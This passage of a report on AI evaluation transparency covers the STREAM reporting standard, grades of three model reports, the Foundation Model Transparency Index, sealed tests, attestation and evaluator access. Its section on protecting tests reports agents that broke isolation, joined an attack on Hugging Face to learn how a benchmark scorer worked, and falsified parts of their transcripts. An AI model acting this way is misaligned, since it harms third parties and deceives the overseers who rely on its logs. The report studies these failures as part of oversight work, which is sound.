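| Threat relevance | 3 | The feared misuse; which scores would indicate or exclude the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of the items; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how consistently |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested; the safeguards active; how the testers drew out its best performance |
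| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; margins of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what would have changed it; a forecast; the time allowed for review; disagreements |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria normally apply to a single test, because some are alternatives. Three of the grading criteria are for human graders and three are for model graders. Three baseline criteria apply if people took the test, and two apply if they didn't.

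On each criterion, a report earns half a point for giving the minimum details and a full point if it also gives all or most of the further details. For a test with human graders, the minimum is their qualifications and any institutional affiliation, and full credit also requires their number and how the company recruited them. A report that gave only the number and the recruitment method would score zero on this criterion. McCaslin and colleagues regard a report as detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion.

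The information must be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives the scores of human experts, a company gets no credit for them unless its report repeats them. This saves readers from searching other documents, but a low grade can result from careless compilation or secrecy.

### Scores that rule a danger in or out

A test rarely gives equally strong evidence for and against a capability. One of STREAM's invented examples is a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which science students average 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has it, and the developer would need to test further.

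At a minimum, a report should state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, the reasons for choosing them, and whether the developer set them before or after running the test. If a test contributes little to the safety assessment, saying so is enough for full credit. This exception is reasonable for minor tests, but a developer could use it to declare a test unimportant after seeing an alarming result.

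### Showing that the testers tried hard enough

A report must at least list its elicitation methods, including how the testers prompted the model and which tools it had. Full credit requires much more detail, such as the limits on time and tokens, the temperature, the process for designing prompts and any data used for extra training. If a report mentions only "custom fine-tuning", readers can't tell how hard the testers tried.

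STREAM's invented results for one model show how much this can matter.

| Test conditions | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 68.8% |
| Additional supporting software | 52.6% | 71.2% |
| Additional software, higher limits, best of five answers | 63.7% | 81.9% |

If the 60% threshold from the previous example applied to this test, the first two averages would rule out expert ability, but the third would not. A company could truthfully publish any one of these rows. The third may exaggerate the danger because testers grade five answers and keep the best, while an attacker has no answer key. Readers need all three rows, with their test conditions, to judge which is closest to the misuse they fear.

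STREAM also calls for reports to describe how hard testers tried to get around any active safeguards, for example in hours of work. Hours are easy to report and compare, but they don't reflect skill. This matters because a tester who knows the latest attacks may find more in a few hours than one who doesn't would find in several weeks.

### What would have changed the conclusion?

STREAM calls for a report to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered that interpretation in advance. A developer that did not register it appears to meet this requirement by saying so, and several items in TRIPOD+AI can be met the same way.

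Under a related criterion, the report should forecast how much better the model may perform in the next three to six months, as people find better prompts and tools. For a model whose weights the developer plans to release, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months. Full credit requires a tentative estimate of when a model in the same family might reach the next risk threshold. Outsiders can later check these forecasts against what happened, which they can't do for most of the other information in a report.

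### Time to think, and disagreements

Another criterion is how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since a team that receives them the night before a launch can hardly argue for a delay. In STREAM's example, testing ends on 23 December, the team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, and the company releases the model on 25 January. STREAM cites press reports that some past releases left only hours or days.

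The report should also state whether staff disagreed about the results in ways that could have affected the conclusion. In the example, three of eight team members dissented. One found the observations from a study of human participants more worrying than its scores, another wanted four to six more weeks of attacks on the safeguards, and the third thought the model would improve faster than the company expected. An outside panel then backed the company's risk rating by two votes to one, and the company agreed to re-evaluate the model sooner than planned.

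Few companies are likely to publish a frank account of their disagreements. It is easier to write that no notable disagreements arose, which outsiders can't check. STREAM partly addresses this by requiring any report that makes this claim to explain how the company would have handled a disagreement, though this explanation doesn't show whether anyone felt free to object.

### Why STREAM grades only the reporting

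A company can earn full marks for a poor test. It can use a model as the grader without comparing the grades with those of experts, or test under only one set of conditions, and still get full marks if it briefly explains why. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn against using the marks to judge whether a model is safe.

The team says it kept the scope narrow to make the standard easy to use and because it had limited time. A narrow scope also helps graders agree. They can usually agree on whether a report gives the number of questions, but biologists may disagree about whether the questions measure anything useful. To check for consistency, the team had five people grade two recent model reports with a near-final version of the standard, then clarified the criteria in response to their feedback.

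A standard that covers only reporting could plausibly still improve the quality of evaluations. A company that has to publish "we did not compare our grader with human experts", and explain why, has some reason to make the comparison next time. But the evidence on medical reporting checklists, where completeness rose slowly if at all, gives little reason to expect a quick effect.

### Three reports from spring 2025

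In October 2025, three members of the STREAM team applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies had not agreed to follow it when they wrote them.

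For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately graded each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle differences, and in a few cases they decided by majority vote. Only one person initially graded the Gemini report, because time was short. The team sent its assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before finalising the grades.

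The headline results use 23 criteria, presumably because of the branches described above. Sixteen were fully or partly met by at least one report, and 8 of those were fully met by at least one test. No report even partly met the other 7, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in enough detail and stating concretely what would have refuted the conclusion.

The figure of 16 overstates how well the reports did. For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best grade that any test in any of the three reports had earned. Individual tests did much worse.

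| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | A detail it gave | A detail it omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | That OpenAI had changed a laboratory test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Thresholds for individual benchmarks | A sample from a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge |
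| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | Scores of human experts |

Each company could improve its report by copying something another company already does. Some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions and the experts' scores, were available in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

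### The virology test that hid an improvement

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In the version that OpenAI used for o3, the model had to choose the one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no better at this task.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer without being told how many there are. In this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format, in which both models scored higher, had not shown o3's improvement over o1, possibly because both had reached a ceiling where better knowledge of virology no longer raised the score.

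This matters for the safety decision as well as for accuracy, because a reader who saw two scores of 59% might conclude that progress in this area had stalled. The o3 report named the format but didn't explain how it could affect the result.

The example doesn't isolate the effect of format, because OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI also couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. The narrower, fair criticism is that a company that chooses an easier format should warn readers that the test may no longer distinguish between strong models.

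### How far the comparison can be trusted

Three reports from one spring can't represent the whole industry, and because Reed and colleagues chose relatively detailed ones, the results probably make the industry look better than it was. They say some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

The same people helped write STREAM and graded companies against it, so their comparison can't show whether STREAM lists the right things. This overlap doesn't make their grades wrong. They published their reasons for each grade and acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of them.

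The July edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table from a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, credits the Claude 4 report with a high level of detail and more than ten evaluations of chemical, biological and related risks. Reed and colleagues, however, found that no test in that report met even half of the 23 criteria. Both assessments can be right, because a report can describe many tests and still omit important details about each one.

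The two assessments differ more directly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Institute's table mentions human baselines, but Reed and colleagues found none for the chemical and biological benchmarks. The Institute may have counted a different document or another kind of test, but readers can't easily tell without a shared rule about what counts.

### What has changed since then

Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that model reports were becoming more detailed. The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute table gives this some support. One entry, for a report that uses Anthropic's risk levels, lists tools and other details of elicitation, versions of the model without safeguards, human comparisons, and thresholds for ruling an ability in or out. These are close to what STREAM requires, though the entry doesn't show whether each test came with all of them.

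Anthropic's 2026 reports are long but not always clear on the basic criteria. STREAM requires a report to state which safeguards were active in each test. The September report describes Mythos 5.1's safeguards inconsistently, so readers may not be able to tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal. The June report contains an error in its description of BenchCAD. Although BenchCAD isn't a chemistry or biology test, the error involves the kind of detail that STREAM's grading criteria cover.

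The most serious finding in OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra is outside the scope of STREAM v1. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections as a result.

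If STREAM applied to hacking, this statement would probably meet the minimum for its first interpretation criterion, which is to state the conclusion about risk and explain how it affected the company's decisions. For full credit, OpenAI would have to explain how much each test contributed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before the release, left the details of testing to the system card, so only the card would count under STREAM's one-document rule.

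When a report finds that a model is dangerous, readers most need to know whether the safeguards will hold. How hard the testers tried matters more when a company says that its model can't do something, because the ability is then still in doubt. STREAM v1 covers safeguards mainly as one of the conditions of a capability test, so it would need more than new examples to suit a report that finds a dangerous capability.

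STREAM's criteria also don't call for a list of revisions. A standard that depends on a single document needs one if companies keep editing that document, because two people could otherwise grade the same report a week apart and reach different results without knowing why. OpenAI's (2026) system card for Astra does list dated revisions, including new versions of some alignment evaluations on 22 September and, a week later, an appendix about always-on agents powered by the model.

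McCaslin and colleagues expected extending STREAM to hacking or AI self-improvement to be relatively straightforward. Extending it to human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI help, will be harder. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they may substitute a harmless organism, and the report has to explain how well the substitute represents the real task. A study lasting a few days may also miss what a determined novice could learn in several months. The STREAM paper offers preliminary advice on such studies, based on interviews with people who have run them, but no criteria.

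### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure much more broadly. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main model, including its training data, computing costs and risks, and how people use it. The 2025 edition, the third, was still in the news in October 2026, when the Brazilian news report *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026) covered it.

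*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

The fall of about 18 points may partly reflect changes in the questions and in the companies scored, rather than companies disclosing less. The researchers changed many of the questions, adding some on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three landed in the middle or bottom group. Harder questions and less open companies would both lower the average, even if every established company had disclosed as much as before.

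The changes for individual companies are more informative, although the new questions affect them too. Wan and colleagues list six whose scores fell.

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points that these companies lost. The new questions could easily explain the small falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but they are a less convincing explanation for Meta, whose score halved. Some companies also clearly disclosed less than before. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was still one of the highest scorers.

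The scores also partly reflect how much work a company put into the Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Companies that prepared their own scored considerably higher, though there were exceptions. OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic didn't, but Anthropic still got credit for everything OpenAI had disclosed except rewards for finding faults in AI models and policies on keeping and deleting data.

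Like Reed and colleagues, the Index finds that companies tend to publish many test results but say little about their methods, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't use the companies' reports to rule out contamination.

This confirmation is only partly independent, because the Index scored the same three models as Reed and colleagues (o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5), and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Index and STREAM. Still, the two teams used different questions and procedures, and both found that results were much easier to obtain than the methods behind them.

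A company's total score on the Index is a poor guide for readers who mainly care about dangerous capabilities. A company can gain points by publishing its energy use and lose them by keeping its licensed data secret, but neither affects whether its tests for weapons-related capabilities were sound.

### Why companies leave things out

Companies have said little publicly about why specific details are missing. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic promises to publish key information about its evaluations, except sensitive details. Neither promise, as McCaslin and colleagues quote it, commits the company to describing its elicitation in full or naming the results that would have changed its mind. Most of the explanations below are suggestions from the STREAM researchers.

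Lack of time is one constraint on these reports. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection that turns model reports into trading cards, lists seven OpenAI models between November 2025 and September 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Several teams and outside testers often contribute to a single report, working to the same release date.

McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria take only a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. Each answer can be short, but a report on many tests needs a lot of them. Up to 18 criteria apply to each test, and five more, on interpretation, can be answered once for the whole report. A report with ten tests could therefore need 185 answers. At two sentences each, they would fill perhaps 15 pages, though a company could save space by describing shared methods once. That much writing is a burden for a small developer, but it adds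 little to the work of a company that already publishes hundreds of pages.

The shortage of time is also a poor excuse for the most revealing omissions. To run the test, a company must already know which version it is testing, how many questions it is using and what the limits are. Writing down what would change its conclusion takes more thought, but the company needs to do that thinking anyway before deciding whether to release the model.

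A better reason to withhold details is that some could help an attacker. For sample questions, Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Readers could still tell whether the test involved recalling facts or planning an experiment. If a detail is too dangerous to print even with parts removed, the company can get credit under STREAM by showing it to an independent body that publicly confirms what it saw.

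Companies may also worry that published questions will end up in training data. This is a good reason not to publish a whole private benchmark, but a weak reason to withhold a single example. Even if every future model memorised that question, the company could leave it out of the score.

Elicitation methods may also have commercial value, because the prompts and software that draw out a model's best performance in a test can improve a product. Reed and colleagues again recommend sharing the details privately with an outside body. This keeps them from competitors, but the company must trust the body, and the body needs the time and skill to judge the methods.

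Wan and colleagues suspect a simpler commercial reason, which is that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank on the Index but gain little from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored near the middle. If the researchers are right, a template that saves time will help only a little, because companies will still have little reason to disclose much more than their rivals.

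## When should evaluation details be withheld, and how can they still be checked?

A good reason to withhold a test question from the public may not apply to a government biologist. Even when a detail is labeled "sensitive", someone still has to decide who should be allowed to see it, and that decision determines how the result can be checked.

The three exceptions to openness in ISED's guidance, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote, call for different remedies.

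Hazardous content has to stay secret the longest. If a test includes correct instructions for part of a weapon, evaluators have to keep it from almost everyone for as long as the instructions work. ISED would let them share it only with vetted recipients who need it for a legitimate purpose. For everyone else, evaluators can describe how the questions were written and validated, perhaps with some synthetic examples.

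ISED suggests securely sending the developer or a government institute any findings that would help attackers. Secrecy matters less once the developer has fixed the fault, though the same attack may still work on other companies' models.

Harmless questions that could enter training data need protection mainly from developers, and only until the authors retire the test.

An evaluator who always shares sensitive details with the developer would therefore handle attack methods well and spoil the unpublished questions.

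### Is commercial secrecy a good reason?

Developers also cite commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold details. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, warns in its report on third-party assessments that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test that relies on company secrets.

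To judge a claim that an evaluation detail is commercially sensitive, it helps to ask what a competitor would gain from the detail and whether the conclusion about risk depends on it. A competitor gains almost nothing from the number of questions in a test or the scores of human experts, but might gain a lot from the model's architecture, which readers seldom need. The hard cases are details that would help a competitor and also affect the conclusion about risk. A source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* said these cases have led to disputes between evaluators and companies.

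METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an attack by OpenAI's agents, shows what companies remove in practice. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version and removed some figures about the amount of data and part of a name that one agent had given itself. METR paraphrased some of the quotations it could not include. It states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

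Commercial secrecy can justify keeping a detail out of a public report, but it rarely justifies keeping it from everyone. A company could share the detail with an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, since the evaluator isn't a competitor, although one who works with several companies could unintentionally pass information between them.

### Publishing part of a test

The simplest remedy is the redacted sample question that Reed and colleagues suggested, or a synthetic question in the same form about something harmless. Neither shows that the other questions are equally good, since the authors can choose their best one. A sample is more convincing if an outsider picks it at random.

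An evaluator can also make part of a test public. Suppose a nonprofit writes 200 biology questions, 120 harmless and 80 hazardous. It publishes 40 of the harmless questions, chosen at random, and withholds the other 80 harmless ones and all the hazardous ones.

A new model answers 34 of the 40 published questions correctly (85%) but only 52 of the 80 harmless held-out ones (65%). The gap, with its 95% margin, is

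$$20 \pm 196\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{40}+\frac{0.65\times0.35}{80}} \approx 20 \pm 15 \text{ points}$$

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. Contamination is a plausible one, but a gap like this has other possible causes:

- The testers may have tuned their prompts on the published questions.
- Readers may have reported mistakes in the published answer key, while mistakes in the hidden one still count against the model.
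- If the authors had not chosen the published questions at random, they might have picked easier ones.
- If the comparison had included the hazardous questions, the model might have refused to answer some of them.

An older model, trained before the nonprofit published anything, can help separate these causes. Suppose it scores 60% on the published questions and 55% on the harmless held-out ones. Since it can't have trained on the published questions, its 5-point gap must have another cause. The new model's gap is 15 points larger, which looks like contamination. But the margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 24 points if the errors are independent, so the test is too small to show whether contamination is the cause. Comparing the two models question by question would probably narrow the margin.

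Similar scores on published and withheld questions don't prove that a model is clean, either. ISED notes that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, which could raise both scores. It therefore argues that test authors must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk much, though evaluators still disagree about how large. It also suggests that impartial third parties keep the withheld questions and run the tests. Even then, the developer receives any question sent to a model on its servers. The question stays secret only if the developer doesn't store it or the evaluator can run the model elsewhere.

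Canary strings offer a weaker check. If every file of the test contains the same long random string, a cooperative developer can search its training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. A tester can also give the model the first half of the string and see whether it completes the rest. If it does, the string was almost certainly in its training data, though perhaps on a page that quoted the string without the questions. If it doesn't, the tester learns little, because someone may have copied the questions without the string, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it.

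### Sealing a test or a prediction

A cryptographic fingerprint lets people prove later that they haven't changed a secret file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which serves as the fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

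The nonprofit could publish the fingerprint of its test file in March, run the test in June, and then show the file to a government institute. If the institute calculates a fingerprint that matches the published one, the nonprofit hasn't altered any questions or answers since March. A developer could do the same with the score it expects, or with the score that would make it delay a release. This method would also suit the registered plans described earlier when they are too sensitive to publish.

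Short messages need an extra step. If a developer seals "the model will score 41%", anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all 101 whole-number percentages and see which one matches. The developer should therefore join a long random number *r* to the message *m* before calculating the fingerprint *c*, and keep both secret until it opens the seal:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The fingerprint proves only that the file existed by the date of publication and hasn't changed since. The questions could still be poor, or the test might never have been run. A developer could also publish fingerprints of two opposite predictions and later reveal only the correct one. A public register of every fingerprinted prediction, including those never revealed, would expose this trick.

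The nonprofit can also seal the questions so that it can reveal a few while keeping the rest secret. It fingerprints each question together with its own random number, then fingerprints the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. With 200 questions, it can prove that any one of them was in the sealed test by revealing that question, its random number and at most eight other codes.

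### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement in which an outside party confirms that it has seen withheld material and reports what it found. It can cover judgements that a fingerprint cannot, such as whether a redacted paragraph undermines the conclusion.

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed what Anthropic removed from the public version. When Anthropic revised the report, METR reviewed the new version and listed how its two reviews differed. Follow-up reviews like this help because companies keep editing their reports after publication.

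METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about another Anthropic report, is more specific about the hidden evidence. The reviewers had seen five passages that the public couldn't see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen of their questions. They tried to mark each place where their conclusions rested on non-public evidence. This helps readers see how much they are taking on trust, which they couldn't learn from a statement such as "outside experts reviewed our findings".

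METR has been less specific at other times. After it published an evaluation of GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong. They included details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list was useful, but it should have been in the report, where every reader would find it.

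Companies can also give assurances to evaluators. For instance, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is better than saying nothing, but both METR and the reader have to take OpenAI's word for it.

### One biology test in three layers

For ISED's three audiences, disclosure of the invented 200-question test might look like this.

| Material | The public | A government institute | The developer |
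|---|---|---|---|
| 40 published questions | Questions and answers, with a canary string | The same | The same |
| 80 harmless held-out questions | Topics, how the authors wrote and checked them, and a fingerprint | Questions and answers | The total score, until the authors retire the test |
| 80 hazardous questions | Broad topics, how experts checked the answers, two synthetic examples and a fingerprint | Questions and answers, on secure computers | Only the questions on which its model gave dangerous help |
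| Ways around the safeguards | Whether the testers succeeded, and after how many hours | Full details | Full details, so that it can fix the fault |
| Results | Totals for each group of questions, with margins of error | Scores and logs for every question | Totals, plus logs for the published questions and the dangerous answers |

The institute can rescore the whole test, look for contamination and publicly confirm the totals. The public can check the arithmetic and judge the published questions, but must rely on the institute for the rest.

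The developer gets more information about attacks than the public does, but it can't see the institute's held-out questions. If the developer is given a hazardous question, the people who wrote it can't safely use it to test the developer's next model and have to write a replacement.

### Protecting the test from the model

The tested model may also try to find out how a test works. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. According to METR, about 1,200 agents communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by accident and were looking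 for a way to pass anyway.

Published information influenced the agents, who inferred from the paper describing the benchmark that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built that check. This is a poor argument for keeping methods secret, because readers still need to know how a test is scored. But even when the general method is public, evaluators have to prevent the model from accessing the scoring program and the answer key.

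Logs also need protection, because outside evaluators rely on them to check how a model reached its score, and a log the model can alter is weaker evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

### How much can outside evaluators see?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator's access in terms of the model, the information about it and the time allowed. With "black-box" access, evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the safeguards off. "Grey-box" access may add the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, or the ability to train it further on the evaluators' own data. "White-box" access covers all the model's internal calculations.

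Deeper access mainly helps evaluators avoid false reassurance. A model that fails every prompt an evaluator tries may succeed after a little extra training, and someone with black-box access would never find out. Information about the system also helps, because an evaluator who knows how a safety filter works can aim tests at its weak points.

Charnock and colleagues combine these aspects into three levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information and might be enough for a small update to an existing model. AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, for a model much more capable than the last. AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information, for instance when the release decision depends on the outside evaluation.

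Time is often the tightest limit. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

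Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. With grey-box access, an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Thieves also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Some tools could reduce these risks. A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment where an evaluator could run a secret test on a secret model, with only the score coming out. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, for example that it doesn't contain a certain file. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

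The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need and checking beforehand that they can keep it safe. This is ordinary security practice, but a company that decides alone what assessors need can leave out the documents that would raise doubts.

### Who checks the evaluators?

Readers also need to know who the evaluators are and what they agreed to. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. The report should also give its reasons, assumptions and limitations for each of these.

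They compared this list with 20 reports from 2023 to 2025. Only seven described the auditors' access or resources, and only three gave any information on how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. All three were papers from AI developers, and this information was mostly about the people hired for human comparisons. The sample also included seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, none of which received any credit for this information. These scores measure disclosure, so they don't show that anyone had a conflict of interest.

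No report stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training or a change in how people use the model. Developers change their models often, so a reader who finds a report a year later can't tell whether it still applies.

The word "assessment" can mislead because it covers different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's work, testing its claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. A biologist hired to help write the company's own test is supplying expertise, and may never have checked the company's conclusions. A developer that credits "third-party experts" in a model report should state which of these jobs they did.

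Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system, with limited internal information | Yes |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Read internal documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
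| AAL-3 | Several years | Examine the model's internals and any area of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Look for deliberate deception across the company's models, computers and management | Not yet |

An audit at the lower levels may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can be correct about one model and still mislead, for example if the company uses a riskier one internally. They therefore want audits to cover the whole company, with conclusions that expire when conditions change. Their proposal would create work for organisations like METR and Apollo Research, which employ several of the co-authors. This conflict of interest doesn't count heavily against the recommendations, since most of them resemble practices in accounting and aviation.

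### Payment and the right to publish

Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties with the companies they audit and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is a good example of such disclosure. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free model use that it valued at about $400,000. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms.

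METR also admits that its need for good relations with AI companies influenced some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Few evaluators are so frank, and refusing payment evidently doesn't remove this kind of dependence.

Anthropic has since improved its terms. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

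Other evaluators have weaker rights under Anthropic's three-tier system. Those in the middle tier get less access than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval before they publish. Two evaluators of the same model could have very different freedom to criticise it, so each should state its tier. Reuters reported earlier in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

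OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. For now, an evaluator whose findings are too unwelcome may not be invited back, though mandatory audits could change that.

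### Does secrecy shelter weak tests?

Critics can reasonably object that a secret test may have a wrong answer key or trivial questions, and that nobody outside will notice. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym show that the people who write and run a test can overlook serious faults, and a secret test has fewer readers who might find them.

Opening a random sample partly answers this objection. Suppose an outside panel of biologists examines 20 of the 160 unpublished questions in the invented test and uses the fingerprints to confirm that they came from the sealed version. If 21 or more of the questions were faulty, the panel would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. Finding none would suggest no more than about one in eight is faulty. The panel must draw the sample itself, and it needs security clearance for the hazardous questions. It could still miss a fault that affects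 the whole test, such as questions that measure textbook knowledge when the danger lies in practical skill.

Outsiders can also test the same ability with their own methods, without seeing the secret questions. If two independent tests agree, the result is less likely to be due to a flaw in just one of them. When authors retire a test, they can publish its harmless questions so that critics can at least find old mistakes.

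These replies work only if someone carries out the checks. If a company withholds its questions, gives no outsider access and publishes no attestation, readers have only its word for the score, even if its reason for secrecy is good.

Where outsiders do have access, the public has to rely on a small number of them. One organisation, METR, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, investigated the Hugging Face attack and holds Anthropic's highest tier of access, so a blind spot at METR could affect what the public learns about several companies. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

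## How much does releasing code and weights add to the risk of misuse?

If someone wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, how much releasing code and weights helps them depends on how much work it saves them and what they would still need.

| Released item | What it could save a person with harmful aims | What that person would still lack |
|---|---|---|
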